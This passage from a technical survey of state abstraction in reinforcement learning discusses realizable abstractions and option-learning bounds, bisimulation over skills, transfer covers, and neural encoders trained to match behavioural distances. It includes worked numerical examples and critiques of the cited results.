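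Abel and colleagues prove bounds for three other conditions. The table assumes rewards of at most 1 and the examples use $\gamma = 0.9$, so no policy can have a value above 10. The examples also use tolerances of 0.01 and $N = 100$ ground states.

| What must nearly match | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the optimal option | $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.1 |
| Its total reward ($\varepsilon_R$) and its discounted probability of ending in each state ($\varepsilon_T$) | $(\varepsilon_R + N\varepsilon_T)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 101 |
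| Its probability of ending in each state after each number of steps ($\tau$), in goal problems only | $\gamma\tau N/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 90 |
| The rewards ($\varepsilon_r$) and block-to-block probabilities ($\varepsilon_p$) of an MDP homomorphism, for every policy over the options | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon_p}{2(1-\gamma)}\big)$ | 1.1 |

All four bounds concern the best policy that the options can express, but the agent still has to find that policy. Abel and colleagues tested how well it does so on a grid of four rooms, with one block per room, a start in the bottom left and a goal in the top right. They computed near-optimal options by dynamic programming and gave them to Double Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning with two tables. With one option per room, the agent found a near-optimal policy even with 100 samples, the fewest tested, because it had nothing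 to choose between. With more options per room, it did worse on the same number of samples but approached the optimum as the number grew. With random options, it failed even after a million samples.

The experiment shows that good options are enough, but the researchers already knew the solution when they built those options. The first three bounds have the same limitation because they compare options with an optimal option. The bounds also leave out the case where a designer supplies an abstract MDP and the agent plans in it.

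### Entry states and abstract moves

In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) start from a given abstract MDP. They treat each abstract action as a prediction that some option that moves from one block to another can achieve a certain result, and they measure how far the best available option falls short of that result.

The prediction only has to hold at the states where the agent can enter a block. The entry states of a block $\bar s$ from a neighbour $\bar p$ are the states in $\bar s$ that the agent can reach in one step from $\bar p$. States where an episode can start also count as entry states. The other states in the block affect the prediction only through the paths that pass through them. The exit states of $\bar s$ are the states outside it that the agent can reach in one step from $\bar s$.

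The agent's previous block is evidence of where it entered the current one. Suppose a corridor of ten cells joins room A on the left to room C on the right, and $\gamma = 0.95$. An agent entering from A needs ten steps to reach C, which multiplies later rewards by $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. An agent entering from C needs one step, for a factor of 0.95. A single transition probability from the corridor to C can't match both. Cipollone and colleagues therefore let the abstract transitions and rewards depend on the previous block as well as the current one, which makes the abstract process a second-order MDP. They leave out earlier blocks because these give much less information about the entry state and would make the model much larger.

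### Comparing an abstract move with an option

An option that starts in state $s$ has two effects that matter outside its block. One is the expected discounted reward that it collects before leaving, $G_o(s)$. The other is its discounted exit probability for each other block $\bar s'$,

$$D_o(\bar s' \mid s) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{the agent leaves on step } k \text{ and lands in } \bar s').$$

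This number is low if the option rarely reaches $\bar s'$, and also if it reaches $\bar s'$ slowly.

The abstract MDP has matching quantities. Taking an abstract action $\bar a$ may leave the agent in the same block for several abstract steps, so the formulas add up all the possible delays. Suppose first that the abstract process is an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\bar\gamma$. On each abstract step, the agent receives reward $r$, stays in the block with probability $q$ and moves to block $\bar s'$ with probability $u(\bar s')$. Then

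$$\tilde D(\bar s') = \frac{\bar\gamma\,u(\bar s')}{1-\bar\gamma q}, \qquad \tilde G = \frac{r}{1-\bar\gamma q}.$$

In the second-order version, the first step has its own probabilities, $q_1$ and $u_1(\bar s')$, for an agent that has just arrived from $\bar p$. Any later steps use $q$ and $u(\bar s')$, for an agent that was already in the block:

$$\tilde D(\bar s') = \bar\gamma\,u_1(\bar s') + \frac{\bar\gamma^2\,q_1\,u(\bar s')}{1-\bar\gamma q}.$$

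An abstract move is $(\alpha,\beta)$-realizable if a single option satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\tilde G - G_o(s)\big) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\gamma)\big(\tilde D(\bar s') - D_o(\bar s' \mid s)\big) \le \beta$$

for every entry state $s$ from $\bar p$ and every other block $\bar s'$. An abstraction is $(\alpha,\beta)$-realizable if all its moves are. The conditions are one-sided, so an option can do better than the abstract move without penalty. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts both errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

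### One move from a near and a far entrance

Cipollone and colleagues illustrate the definition with a deterministic grid at $\gamma = 0.95$. The agent enters block 1 from block 2 and wants to reach block 3. One entry state is 11 steps from block 3 and another is 21 steps away, so the best discounted exit probabilities are $0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$ and $0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$. If an abstract move has $\tilde D = 0.6$ and $\bar\gamma = 0.95$, the agent in the abstract model moves to block 3 with probability 0.079 on each step and otherwise stays put.

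The best option falls short of 0.6 by 0.03 from the near entrance and by 0.26 from the far one. The paper allows a shortfall of 0.09, so it concludes that the move isn't realizable. In a second grid, where the entry states are close together, the same move is realizable.

The example compares 0.09 directly with the exit probabilities, but the definition first multiplies the difference by $1-\gamma = 0.05$. On the definition's scale, the tolerance should be $\beta = 0.0045$, and the two shortfalls are 0.0016 and 0.013. With $\beta = 0.09$, the second condition would always hold, because no exit probability exceeds 0.0475 on that scale.

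Lowering the abstract number to 0.4 would make the move realizable from both entrances, but it would also make the route look worse than it is for an agent at the near entrance. The second-order model doesn't help, because the agent comes from block 2 in both cases. The problem is the grouping, and the fix is to split one of the blocks so that the two entrances have different abstract histories.

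Jong and Stone's four-state example fails for a similar reason. An abstract reward of 3 for the X = 1 block cannot be realized from the poor state, where the reward is at most 1, and any lower abstract reward undervalues the rich state.

### How much the options can lose

Realizability alone doesn't make an abstraction useful. An abstract MDP in which every reward and every exit probability is 0 satisfies both conditions, since any option does at least as well. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the abstraction to be admissible, meaning that for every block-to-block option, some abstract action has a reward and exit probabilities to every other block at least as high as the option's from every entry state. Then for every ground policy, some abstract policy is worth at least as much.

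Now solve an abstraction that is both admissible and $(\alpha,\beta)$-realizable, and replace each action of its best policy with an option that realizes it. If there are $K$ blocks and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting ground policy loses at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{K\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}.$$

The proof first bounds the loss from one option. The option can collect up to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ less reward than the abstract move. Its exit probability for each of the other blocks can also be up to $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ too low, and missing a block loses at most $1/(1-\bar\gamma)$, the largest abstract value. The next option starts at least one step later, so discounting multiplies its loss by at most $\gamma$, and summing the losses over all options gives the remaining factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The options therefore achieve nearly the abstract value, which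 by admissibility is at least the optimal ground value.

The number of ground states doesn't appear in the bound, and the ground MDP can have continuous states. Each option only has to satisfy conditions within its own block, so an agent can learn the options separately and combine them without optimizing the whole policy again.

The numbers are still discouraging. With three blocks, $\gamma = \bar\gamma = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is

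$$\frac{3 \times 0.001}{0.05^2 \times 0.05} = 24,$$

while no policy can have a value above 20. A tolerance of 0.001 is already strict. An option that takes 12 steps for an 11-step crossing falls short by 0.0014, so this $\beta$ doesn't allow even one wasted step.

Part of the gap comes from assuming that any option might last only one step. If every option the policy uses takes at least 11 steps, the next option's loss is multiplied by at most 0.57 instead of 0.95. The same proof then gives $1.2/(1-0.57) \approx 2.8$ instead of 24.

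A smaller abstract discount factor would also tighten the bound and make planning easier, because the planner would need to look fewer steps ahead. Cipollone and colleagues show that an admissible abstraction must have $\bar\gamma = \gamma$ if some option leaves a block in one step or collects a reward of 1 on every step. A smaller $\bar\gamma$ therefore requires blocks that take a long time to leave and rewards that come rarely. The first condition rules out most ordinary maps, because a robot that has just come through a door can usually go back out in one step.

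### Beyond bisimulation

Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP homomorphism is a perfectly realizable abstraction, with $\alpha = \beta = 0$. Under a homomorphism, each abstract action has a counterpart in every state of a block, and all the counterparts have the same reward and the same block-to-block probabilities. The realizing option takes the counterpart in each state until the agent leaves the block. At every step, the agent stays in the block or moves to each other block with the same probabilities as in the abstract MDP, so the sums over how long it might stay are also the same. Bisimulation is the special case in which the counterparts have the same action label.

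They also state that every homomorphism is admissible, but their proof covers only options that repeat one abstract action, and the claim fails for options that switch. Suppose a block has two cells. In either cell, waiting gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other cell, while leaving gives 0 and takes it out of the block, so the cells are bisimilar. An option that waits in the first cell and leaves from the second earns 1 and has an exit probability of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. Under the abstract action "wait" the agent never leaves the block, and under "leave" it earns nothing, so neither action is at least as good as the option on both reward and exit probability. Homomorphisms still transfer optimal policies because their abstract and ground optimal values are equal, and the loss bound requires nothing more from admissibility.

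An example with three states and one action shows that the reverse doesn't hold. State 0 leads to state 1, and state 1 leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Each episode starts in state 0. The abstraction merges states 0 and 1. This is not a homomorphism, because state 1 always moves directly to the block containing state 2 and state 0 never does.

The right abstract MDP leaves the merged block with probability $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ on each step. Its discounted exit probability is then

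$$\frac{\gamma \cdot \gamma/(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma/(1+\gamma)} = \gamma^2,$$

the same as for the ground process, which always takes exactly two steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the probability of leaving is 0.487. (A probability of 1/2 would also take two steps on average, but discounting would make it worth slightly more.) The abstraction is admissible and perfectly realizable, so planning with it loses nothing.

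This example also violates $Q^*$-irrelevance and $a^*$-irrelevance. At $\gamma = 0.95$, state 0 has value 18.05 and state 1 has value 19, while the merged block has value 18.05. The abstract value is correct for state 0, where the agent enters the block, but wrong for state 1, where the agent never has to choose an option again. Admissible and perfectly realizable abstractions are therefore a well-defined class that transfers optimal behaviour even when the states in a block have different transitions and values.

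### Learning the options

To turn an abstract plan into behaviour, an agent needs an option for each move in the plan. Cipollone and colleagues formulate the search for each option as a constrained MDP, in which a policy maximizes a main reward while collecting at least a set amount of certain extra rewards. The main reward is the usual reward inside the current block. Each other block $\bar s'$ has its own extra reward, equal to 1 on arrival there, and the agent must collect at least $\tilde D(\bar s') - \beta/(1-\gamma)$ of it. In the grid example, the allowed shortfall is 0.09, so the discounted probability of exiting to block 3 must be at least 0.51.

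These constraints replace the programmer's guess, required in MAXQ, about how good each ending of a subtask is. Solving the constrained problem as a linear program gives the value of each ending as a bonus for finishing in that neighbouring block.

Their algorithm, RARL, receives an abstraction and learns the options by acting in the ground MDP:

1. Set up a separate learner for every abstract move, meaning every combination of previous block, current block and abstract action.
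2. Plan in the abstract MDP.
3. Follow the plan. If the current move already has an option, run it. If not, hand control to the learner for that move until the agent leaves the block.
4. When a learner finds a good enough option, store it and estimate the reward it collects.
5. If the abstract reward for that move is clearly higher than the estimate, lower it and plan again.

Suppose the abstract MDP gives a total reward of 6 for passing through a storeroom, but the best real option there earns 1. The agent plans a route through the storeroom and learns an option worth 1. RARL then reduces the abstract reward to 1 plus a small margin, and the next plan may avoid the room. Abstract rewards that are too high therefore encourage exploration, and each one misleads the agent only until it has learned the corresponding option.

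RARL can't repair the transitions or the grouping. The flawed maps in the reward-shaping tests had a false passage to the goal, and no option satisfies the constraints for a move through such a passage. The learner for that move could keep control of the block indefinitely without returning an option. RARL also never raises a reward, so an abstract MDP that undervalues a good room can keep the agent away from it permanently. The guarantee therefore assumes that the abstraction is admissible, that its transitions are realizable within $\beta$, and that its only large errors are rewards that are too high.

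Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, RARL's loss is at most the earlier bound plus $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in all but

$$\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\left(K^2 f + \ln\frac{2M}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes. Here $M$ is the number of abstract moves, which is at most $K^2$ times the number of abstract actions, and $f$ is the number of episodes one learner needs. With three blocks, two abstract actions, $f = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 32 million episodes. Training all 18 learners one after another would take 18,000. The formula is so much larger mainly because it allows for an agent that reaches an unlearned move in only one episode out of a hundred.

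The number of episodes grows in proportion to $f$, the amount of experience needed to learn within one block, not the size of the whole ground MDP. If several blocks are identical, such as the rooms of a hotel, their learners can share data and learn one option that works in all of them.

Cipollone and colleagues also assume that old options remain valid when the agent begins to arrive at different entry states. This can fail because each learner trains on the entry states that the agent happens to reach at the time, and RARL never retrains a stored option. Suppose the agent learns to cross a hall while it always arrives by the south door. If a new option in the previous room later brings it to the north door, the stored option may work poorly from there. The paper reports no experiments, so how often the assumption fails in practice is unknown.

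### Bisimulation over skills

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) defines bisimulation over a fixed set of options, called skills, instead of single actions. Two states may share a block if the same skills are available in both and each skill has the same expected discounted reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each block from both states. When the skills are single actions, this is ordinary bisimulation.

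Under ordinary bisimulation, the colours had to stay in separate blocks because pressing the alarm button carries a larger penalty in a blue room. If the only skills are "go to the door" and "go outside", neither presses the button, so the colours can share a block. In the carpeted room example, going to the door takes longer in a blue room. The discounted probabilities therefore differ (0.64 and 0.88), and the colours must stay apart unless there is no discounting.

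The best policy on these blocks is optimal among policies that choose from the available skills, but it may not be optimal in the ground MDP. For example, if the only skill for leaving a room uses the nearer door, no grouping of states can recover a shorter trip through the other door. Abel and colleagues' bound covers this loss from limited skills for options that stop at block boundaries.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a grouping that works for a set of skills still works when the agent must choose sequences of those skills in advance. Longer skills built from shorter ones therefore never need a finer grouping, and they can permit a coarser one. For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and 0 on the next step, another gives 0 now and 1 on the next step, and then both processes end. Ordinary bisimulation separates them. Over a two-step skill at $\gamma = 0.9$, both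 have a discounted return of 0.9 and end in the same place.

A test of the idea used a neural network that learns skills and abstract states together from recorded data. The planner searches over sequences of skills using only the abstract state, while a low-level policy sees the full state and carries out each skill. The experiments used two simulated mazes, one with a moving point and one with a four-legged ant, and compared skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps under different limits on how much information the abstract state could hold. When the limit was loose, all skill lengths succeeded about equally often. As it tightened, the planners with shorter skills failed first.

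This pattern fits the theory, but the shorter skills were also at a disadvantage because errors from a noisy abstract state had more chances to build up. Every planner looked 80 steps ahead, which takes 16 predictions with 5-step skills and only 4 with 20-step skills. In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues trained separate networks to recover parts of the ant's state from the abstract state. A model with 20-step skills stored 56 bits and a model with 5-step skills stored 121, yet the 20-step model gave the ant's position more accurately (an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect). At the same number of bits, models with longer skills kept less about joint angles and velocities, which matter for walking but not for choosing a route.

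On six tasks from OGBench, a set of tests for reaching goals after learning from recorded data, the method succeeded in 60% of trials on average. HIQL, the best of six methods without a learned model, succeeded in 71%. The new method was the best on a medium-sized maze with a moving point, at 95%, but on a large maze with the ant it succeeded in only 49% of trials, compared with 91% for HIQL.

### Carrying skills to a new task

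An option for one block can be useful in another task only if the agent can recognize where it applies. Vereecken and colleagues formalize this with the transfer cover. A function for each task maps its ground states to a set of abstract states that both tasks share. The transfer cover is the set of ground states in the new task whose abstract state also occurs in the old one. A policy learned on the abstract states of the old task gives the agent an action in exactly the states in the cover.

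Suppose a robot has learned to cross red and blue rooms using a policy that depends on its position and the wall colour. It then moves to a building where three of the ten rooms are green, so the cover is the other seven. If the abstraction drops colour, the cover grows to all ten rooms, but the robot must behave the same way in rooms of every colour. If the blue rooms have holes in the floor, the larger cover isn't worth the worse policy. Vereecken and colleagues argue that, outside trivial cases, no abstraction has both the largest possible cover and the best possible policies.

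The cover also depends on how the abstract states are labelled. Two abstractions can group the states of the new task in the same way and still have different covers if one of them gives a block a label that never occurred in the old task. But renaming the blocks changes nothing within a single task.

Vereecken and colleagues address the limited coverage by defining policies for individual skills instead of for the whole task. Each skill uses abstract states that describe what is likely to happen near the agent. The agent can call a skill wherever it applies and use ordinary actions elsewhere. They learned the skills from demonstrations, and the skills considerably sped up learning in tasks the agent had not seen.

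## Abstractions learned by neural networks

Most of the abstractions so far sort a list of states into blocks. A robot with a camera has no such list, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning handles this with an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a list of numbers called a code. The agent chooses its actions from the code alone. Observations with the same code form a block, and observations with similar codes usually lead to similar actions. Many methods therefore train the encoder to place the codes of two observations as far apart as the observations' bisimulation distance, so that the code leaves out irrelevant details such as wall colour.

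### Training codes to match distances

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compare five methods of this kind and show that they share one recipe. Training takes pairs of recorded transitions. Suppose observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ gave rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and led to $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. The target distance is

$$y = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, D\big(\phi(x_1'),\phi(x_2')\big),$$

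and training adjusts the encoder $\phi$ to bring the distance between $\phi(x_1)$ and $\phi(x_2)$ closer to $y$.

An exact bisimulation metric would use the rearrangement cost $W_d$ introduced earlier as $D$, but $W_d$ takes too long to compute for images. DBC (Deep Bisimulation for Control) trains another network to predict the next code as a normal distribution, because the distance between two normal distributions has a simple formula. MICo instead draws one next observation for each state and uses the distance between the codes of the two observations.

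Sampling in this way changes the distance. In the original room, where wall colour makes no difference, far-red and far-blue are bisimilar and should be at distance 0. But if one robot's wheels slip and the other's don't, the sampled next states differ. For a robot that always steps forward, MICo's distance between far-red and far-blue is 0.56, the same as its distance from far-red to itself. Luo and colleagues note that MICo generally gives equivalent observations a distance of 0 only if both the policy and the transitions are deterministic.

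DeepMDP trains its encoder so that one network can predict the reward, and another the next code, from the current code and the action. These are the two conditions of bisimulation written as training losses, and they don't use distances between states. Several distance-based methods add one or both of these losses to their own.

### Why the result is rarely a bisimulation

An encoder can fit its training data perfectly and still have the wrong distances. Suppose the data contain one forward step from far-red to door-red and one from far-blue to door-blue, both with reward 0, and nothing about what happens at the doors. An encoder could place the two door states 1 apart and the two far states 0.9 apart. The target for the far states is then $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the training error is 0, although the true distances are all 0. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based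 Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that distances can be wrong in this way, by any amount, whenever the policy leads to states that are missing from the data.

Data from a single environment can also fail to show which features matter. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen, where the wallpaper is irrelevant. If the wallpaper correlated with the position of the dishes in every training kitchen, an encoder could track either and predict equally well. Zhang and colleagues train on several environments that differ in their irrelevant features and look for the variables that predict reward in all of them.

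The targets also change during training because each one includes the encoder's own codes for the next observations, so correcting one pair changes the targets of others. Luo and colleagues add that the distances are meant to describe the current policy, but the recorded rewards come from a mixture of older policies. The network that predicts the next code also makes errors, and the losses for learning values push the encoder's weights in other directions.

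Even with perfect data, the codes may be unable to reproduce the target distances. *PAMD* (2026) emphasizes that generalization depends on how well the code space can do this. For example, an MDP might have four states and two actions, both of which end the episode. The rewards for the two actions are 0 and 0 in state A, 1 and 1 in B, 1 and −1 in C, and −1 and 1 in D. The bisimulation distance between two states is the largest difference in reward over the two actions, which is 1 between A and each other state, and 2 between any two of B, C and D. If codes use ordinary straight-line distance, A must lie exactly halfway between B and C, and also halfway between B and D. C and D would then be the same point, although they should be 2 apart, so no encoder can match these distances, however large the network.

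In *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, Biza, Platt and colleagues (2020) train an encoder that sorts observations into a fixed number of clusters, learns transition probabilities between the clusters, and predicts action values. They prove that the lowest possible loss gives a bisimulation under strong assumptions, including deterministic transitions, a deterministic encoder, and enough clusters. On a grid with 30 rows and three columns, where only the column matters, the encoder used six clusters for the three columns, which is a bisimulation but not the coarsest one.

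### Distances relative to one policy

The full bisimulation metric, which Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend to states in different MDPs, takes a maximum over all actions that is hard to estimate from samples. All five methods in Luo and colleagues' comparison therefore use distances relative to one policy $\pi$, or MICo's variant of them:

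$$d^\pi(s_1,s_2) = |R^\pi(s_1) - R^\pi(s_2)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(T^\pi(\cdot \mid s_1),\, T^\pi(\cdot \mid s_2)\big).$$

Here $R^\pi$ and $T^\pi$ are the reward and transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$, so they don't depend on actions that $\pi$ never takes. In the room with the alarm button, the full distance between red and blue states is 10, but the distance relative to a policy that never presses the button is 0.

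Ignoring those actions causes trouble when one of them is better than what the policy does now. Take the building where one room in ten is blue and has a hole in the floor, and suppose the robot currently takes the detour in every room and receives 0.6. The detour works the same way in both colours, so far-red and far-blue are at distance 0, and an encoder that matches this distance merges them. But stepping forward is worth 0.88 in a red room and −1 in a blue one. The best policy steps forward only in red rooms and earns 0.85 on average. With the colours merged, the robot can do no better than stepping forward everywhere, which earns 0.69. The distance would separate the colours if the policy treated them differently, but the policy can't do so until the encoder separates them. In practice, exploration and the loss for learning values can separate the codes.

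A policy-relative distance can also separate states that differ only in irrelevant details. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 0.9 now or wait one step for a reward of 1, which are equally good at $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that takes the reward now in red rooms and waits in blue ones is optimal. Relative to this policy, red and blue rooms are $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$ apart, although colour affects only the policy's arbitrary choice. Luo and colleagues point out that these distances are guaranteed to filter out noise only if the policy ignores the noise, and that even an optimal policy may not ignore it.

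### An objective that needs no rewards

When rewards are rare, reward-based distances between states give an encoder little to learn from. If every recorded reward is 0, giving all observations the same code satisfies the distance loss perfectly. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train encoders towards a property that doesn't involve rewards. They call an abstraction Markov if, for every policy that acts on the abstract states, the earlier abstract states and actions add no information about the current ground state once the current abstract state is known.

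In the original room, the odds that the walls are blue stay even no matter how many forward steps have failed, so an abstraction that drops colour is Markov. In the carpeted room, one failure raises the odds to 4 to 1, so the same abstraction isn't Markov. An abstraction can also be Markov and still be unable to express an optimal policy. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in a red room and −1 in a blue one. The odds of blue are still even, so the abstraction without colour is Markov, and it correctly gives the button an average reward of 0. But a robot that could see the colour would press the button only in red rooms.

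Allen and colleagues prove that two conditions together are sufficient for a Markov abstraction, and turn each into a loss:

1. A network must predict which action the agent took from the codes before and after it.
2. Another network must tell real pairs of consecutive codes from pairs that the trainer has made by shuffling.

They can also penalize consecutive codes that are too far apart. The encoder can't collapse by giving every observation the same code, because that would fail both tests.

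Accurately predicting the action doesn't guarantee that an abstraction is Markov. In one counterexample, the abstraction merges two states, and the action that leaves the merged block leads back to wherever the agent came from. The blocks before and after a move always determine the action, so the prediction can be perfect. But the next block depends on where the agent was earlier, so the abstraction isn't Markov.

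The shuffling test requires more of the encoder than the theorem does, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. In the original room, wall colour never changes during an episode, so two observations with different wall colours must be a shuffled pair. About half of the pairs shuffled from different episodes differ in this way, and an encoder that keeps the colour makes them easier to identify. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for keeping a detail that the abstraction could safely drop. *StarWM* (2026) raises the same concern about videos playing behind a simulated robot, where a smoothly changing background helps such a method recognize consecutive frames.

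Allen and colleagues first tested the objective on a 6×6 grid, where the agent saw only noisy images. They trained the encoder on random moves without rewards, froze it, and trained a standard agent on its output. Over 300 runs, this agent learned as well as one that received its true position. But an encoder trained only to predict actions worked equally well, although that training alone doesn't ensure a Markov abstraction. For simulated robot tasks, they added the objective to RAD, a method that trains on randomly altered images. The combination learned faster than RAD alone on four tasks and slower on one, usually reaching the same final score.

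### Learning from a fixed dataset

The problem of missing transitions is worst in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Methods that use distances relative to a policy often do worse in this setting than simpler methods, even though the policy that gathered the data never changes, which might be expected to help. Zang and colleagues set out to explain why.

Besides missing transitions, Zang and colleagues identify a problem of scale. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target distances can reach 100. But SimSR, one of the five methods that Luo and colleagues compare, measures the distance between codes by the angle between them, and this distance is at most 1. Zang and colleagues therefore multiply the reward differences by $1-\gamma$, which keeps every target within range. Without this change, the codes in one test used fewer and fewer dimensions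 as training continued, and SimSR failed on almost every dataset of simulated robots. With it, SimSR performed about as well as the offline method that uses its codes.

They also give more weight to pairs whose target is above the current distance than to pairs whose target is below it, so the learned distance moves from the average towards the largest value that the data support. This weighting can't rule out the example with the two door states, because the error there is exactly 0 under any weighting.

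The main comparison used eight sets of images recorded from a simulated cheetah and a simulated walker, with three runs each. With the modifications, SimSR's average score rose from 438 to 512 and MICo's from 339 to 406, though the paper's printed totals imply 505 rather than 512 for SimSR. The best of four methods that don't use behavioural distances averaged 446. The modified SimSR scored highest on five of the eight sets.

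These gains show that the changes help the agent, but not that the distances are accurate. Zang and colleagues bound the error in the policy's values by the error in the distances divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$ after rescaling, plus a term for how coarsely the encoder groups states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the distances allows an error of 100 in the values, which is the largest value any policy could have.

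### Do the distances explain the scores?

Luo and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They tested the five distance-based methods, DeepMDP, and SAC (soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that the others build on) in 370 combinations of simulated robot tasks and noise. In 20 tasks the agent received measurements such as joint angles, mixed with random numbers, and in 14 it received images with altered backgrounds. Each combination had 12 or 5 runs, and scores could range from 0 to 1,000.

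SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both, while DBC, the usual baseline for distance learning, was consistently worst. Luo and colleagues then tested every method on six tasks with measurements after adding layer normalization, which rescales each code to a standard average and spread. The averages over the six tasks are as follows.

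| Method | Learns distances | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Rescaling the codes more than doubled DeepMDP's average and raised it to the level of SimSR, which already had its own normalization. SimSR also depends heavily on its loss for predicting the next code. Its lead over the other methods is therefore little evidence of the value of learning distances.

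To measure the codes directly, Luo and colleagues define a denoising factor. They compare the average distance between codes of observations with the same relevant state but different noise, $P$, with the average distance between codes of randomly chosen observations, $N$:

$$\text{denoising factor} = \frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

If $P = 1$ and $N = 3$, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores all the noise and keeps every relevant detail scores 1, but so does one that keeps only one relevant fact, such as whether the robot is in the left or right half of the room. A high factor therefore shows that an encoder ignores noise, but it doesn't show that the encoder satisfies bisimulation or even that it can express a good policy.

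The factor also depends on which states a policy visits, so the study compared encoders on data from the same kind of agent. SAC gathered the data, and a separate encoder learned from it without affecting SAC's behaviour. Learning distances removed some noise, but learning to predict the next code removed more. Adding the distance loss to the prediction loss generally gave no further improvement.

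Many earlier studies used grayscale videos as distracting backgrounds. Luo and colleagues found these hardly more difficult than a plain background, and even SAC's score fell little on unfamiliar videos. Colour videos were harder, and every method struggled with unfamiliar images after training with one fixed image as the background. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses the Distracting Control Suite, which can play colour videos, change the robot's colour and move the camera. On six tasks with unfamiliar videos, two baselines that train on altered images without learning distances averaged only 270 and 343. On one task a baseline scored 249 ± 271, so showing that another method is better would take many runs.

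### Counting errors only where the agent goes

If encoders score well without satisfying bisimulation, a weaker condition may explain why. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) propose one in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Like bisimulation, it compares rewards and transitions, but it weights each error by how often a policy visits the state and takes the action, discounting later visits. They call an abstraction with small weighted errors a successor-weighted model reduction.

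One example is an endless chain with a goal at its left end. Moving left is always best, so an abstraction with one block for the goal and one for everything else can express the optimal policy. But the states in the second block have different values, so the abstraction satisfies only $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which doesn't guarantee a good plan.

Suppose the agent starts 20 steps from the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Averaged over the agent's discounted visits, a step left from the large block reaches the goal with probability 0.015. The true probability is 0 in 19 of the 20 states and 1 in the last. The absolute differences in block-to-block probabilities add up to an error of 0.03 in each of the 19 states and 1.97 in the last. A condition on the largest error would rule out the abstraction, but the weighted error is only 0.05 because the agent reaches the last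 state late and discounting gives it little weight.

For an agent that plans with the abstraction, Mustakim and Lehnert prove that the loss from the starting state is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[e_R(d) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,V_{\max}\,e_T(d)\Big].$$

Here $e_R$ and $e_T$ are the weighted errors in rewards and transitions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The sum has one term weighted by the optimal policy's visits and one weighted by the visits of the policy obtained from the abstraction. Both are necessary because an abstract MDP could be accurate along the best route but wrongly predict a large reward elsewhere. Unlike Abel and colleagues' bound for rewards and transitions, this one doesn't grow with the number of states, but it is still loose. In the chain it is 5.3, although the loss is 0 and the best policy's value from the start is only 0.14.

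The choice of policy can ruin the abstraction, just as it can with policy-relative distances. An agent that always moves right along the chain never sees a reward, so merging the whole chain into a single block gives zero weighted error. A designer would need the weights of two policies that nobody knows until the problem is solved.

Mustakim and Lehnert also show that a coarse abstraction can help an agent in larger versions of a problem. In their version of the children's game of hot and cold, an agent on an endless grid learns only whether its last move took it closer to a hidden goal. The abstraction keeps the last few moves and their results. They worked out the best actions for starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested the agent up to 50 steps away. The agent made many mistakes when it remembered one or two moves and did much better when it remembered four. With longer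 memories it did worse again, because it met sequences that never occurred near the goal and had to act at random. They built these abstractions by hand and leave learning them to future work.

### Trading detail against lost value

An agent could also start with a coarse abstraction and refine it only when the coarseness becomes the main source of error. Rosas develops this idea using rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information a compressed message must keep to stay within a given error. The method gives each state a probability of belonging to each abstract state, and does the same for actions. It then minimizes

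$$\text{information about states} + \lambda \times \text{information about actions} + \beta \times \text{distortion}.$$

The information terms measure, in bits, how much the abstraction retains. The distortion is the average behavioural distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it in the abstract MDP. A small $\beta$ gives a coarse abstraction, and raising $\beta$ adds detail.

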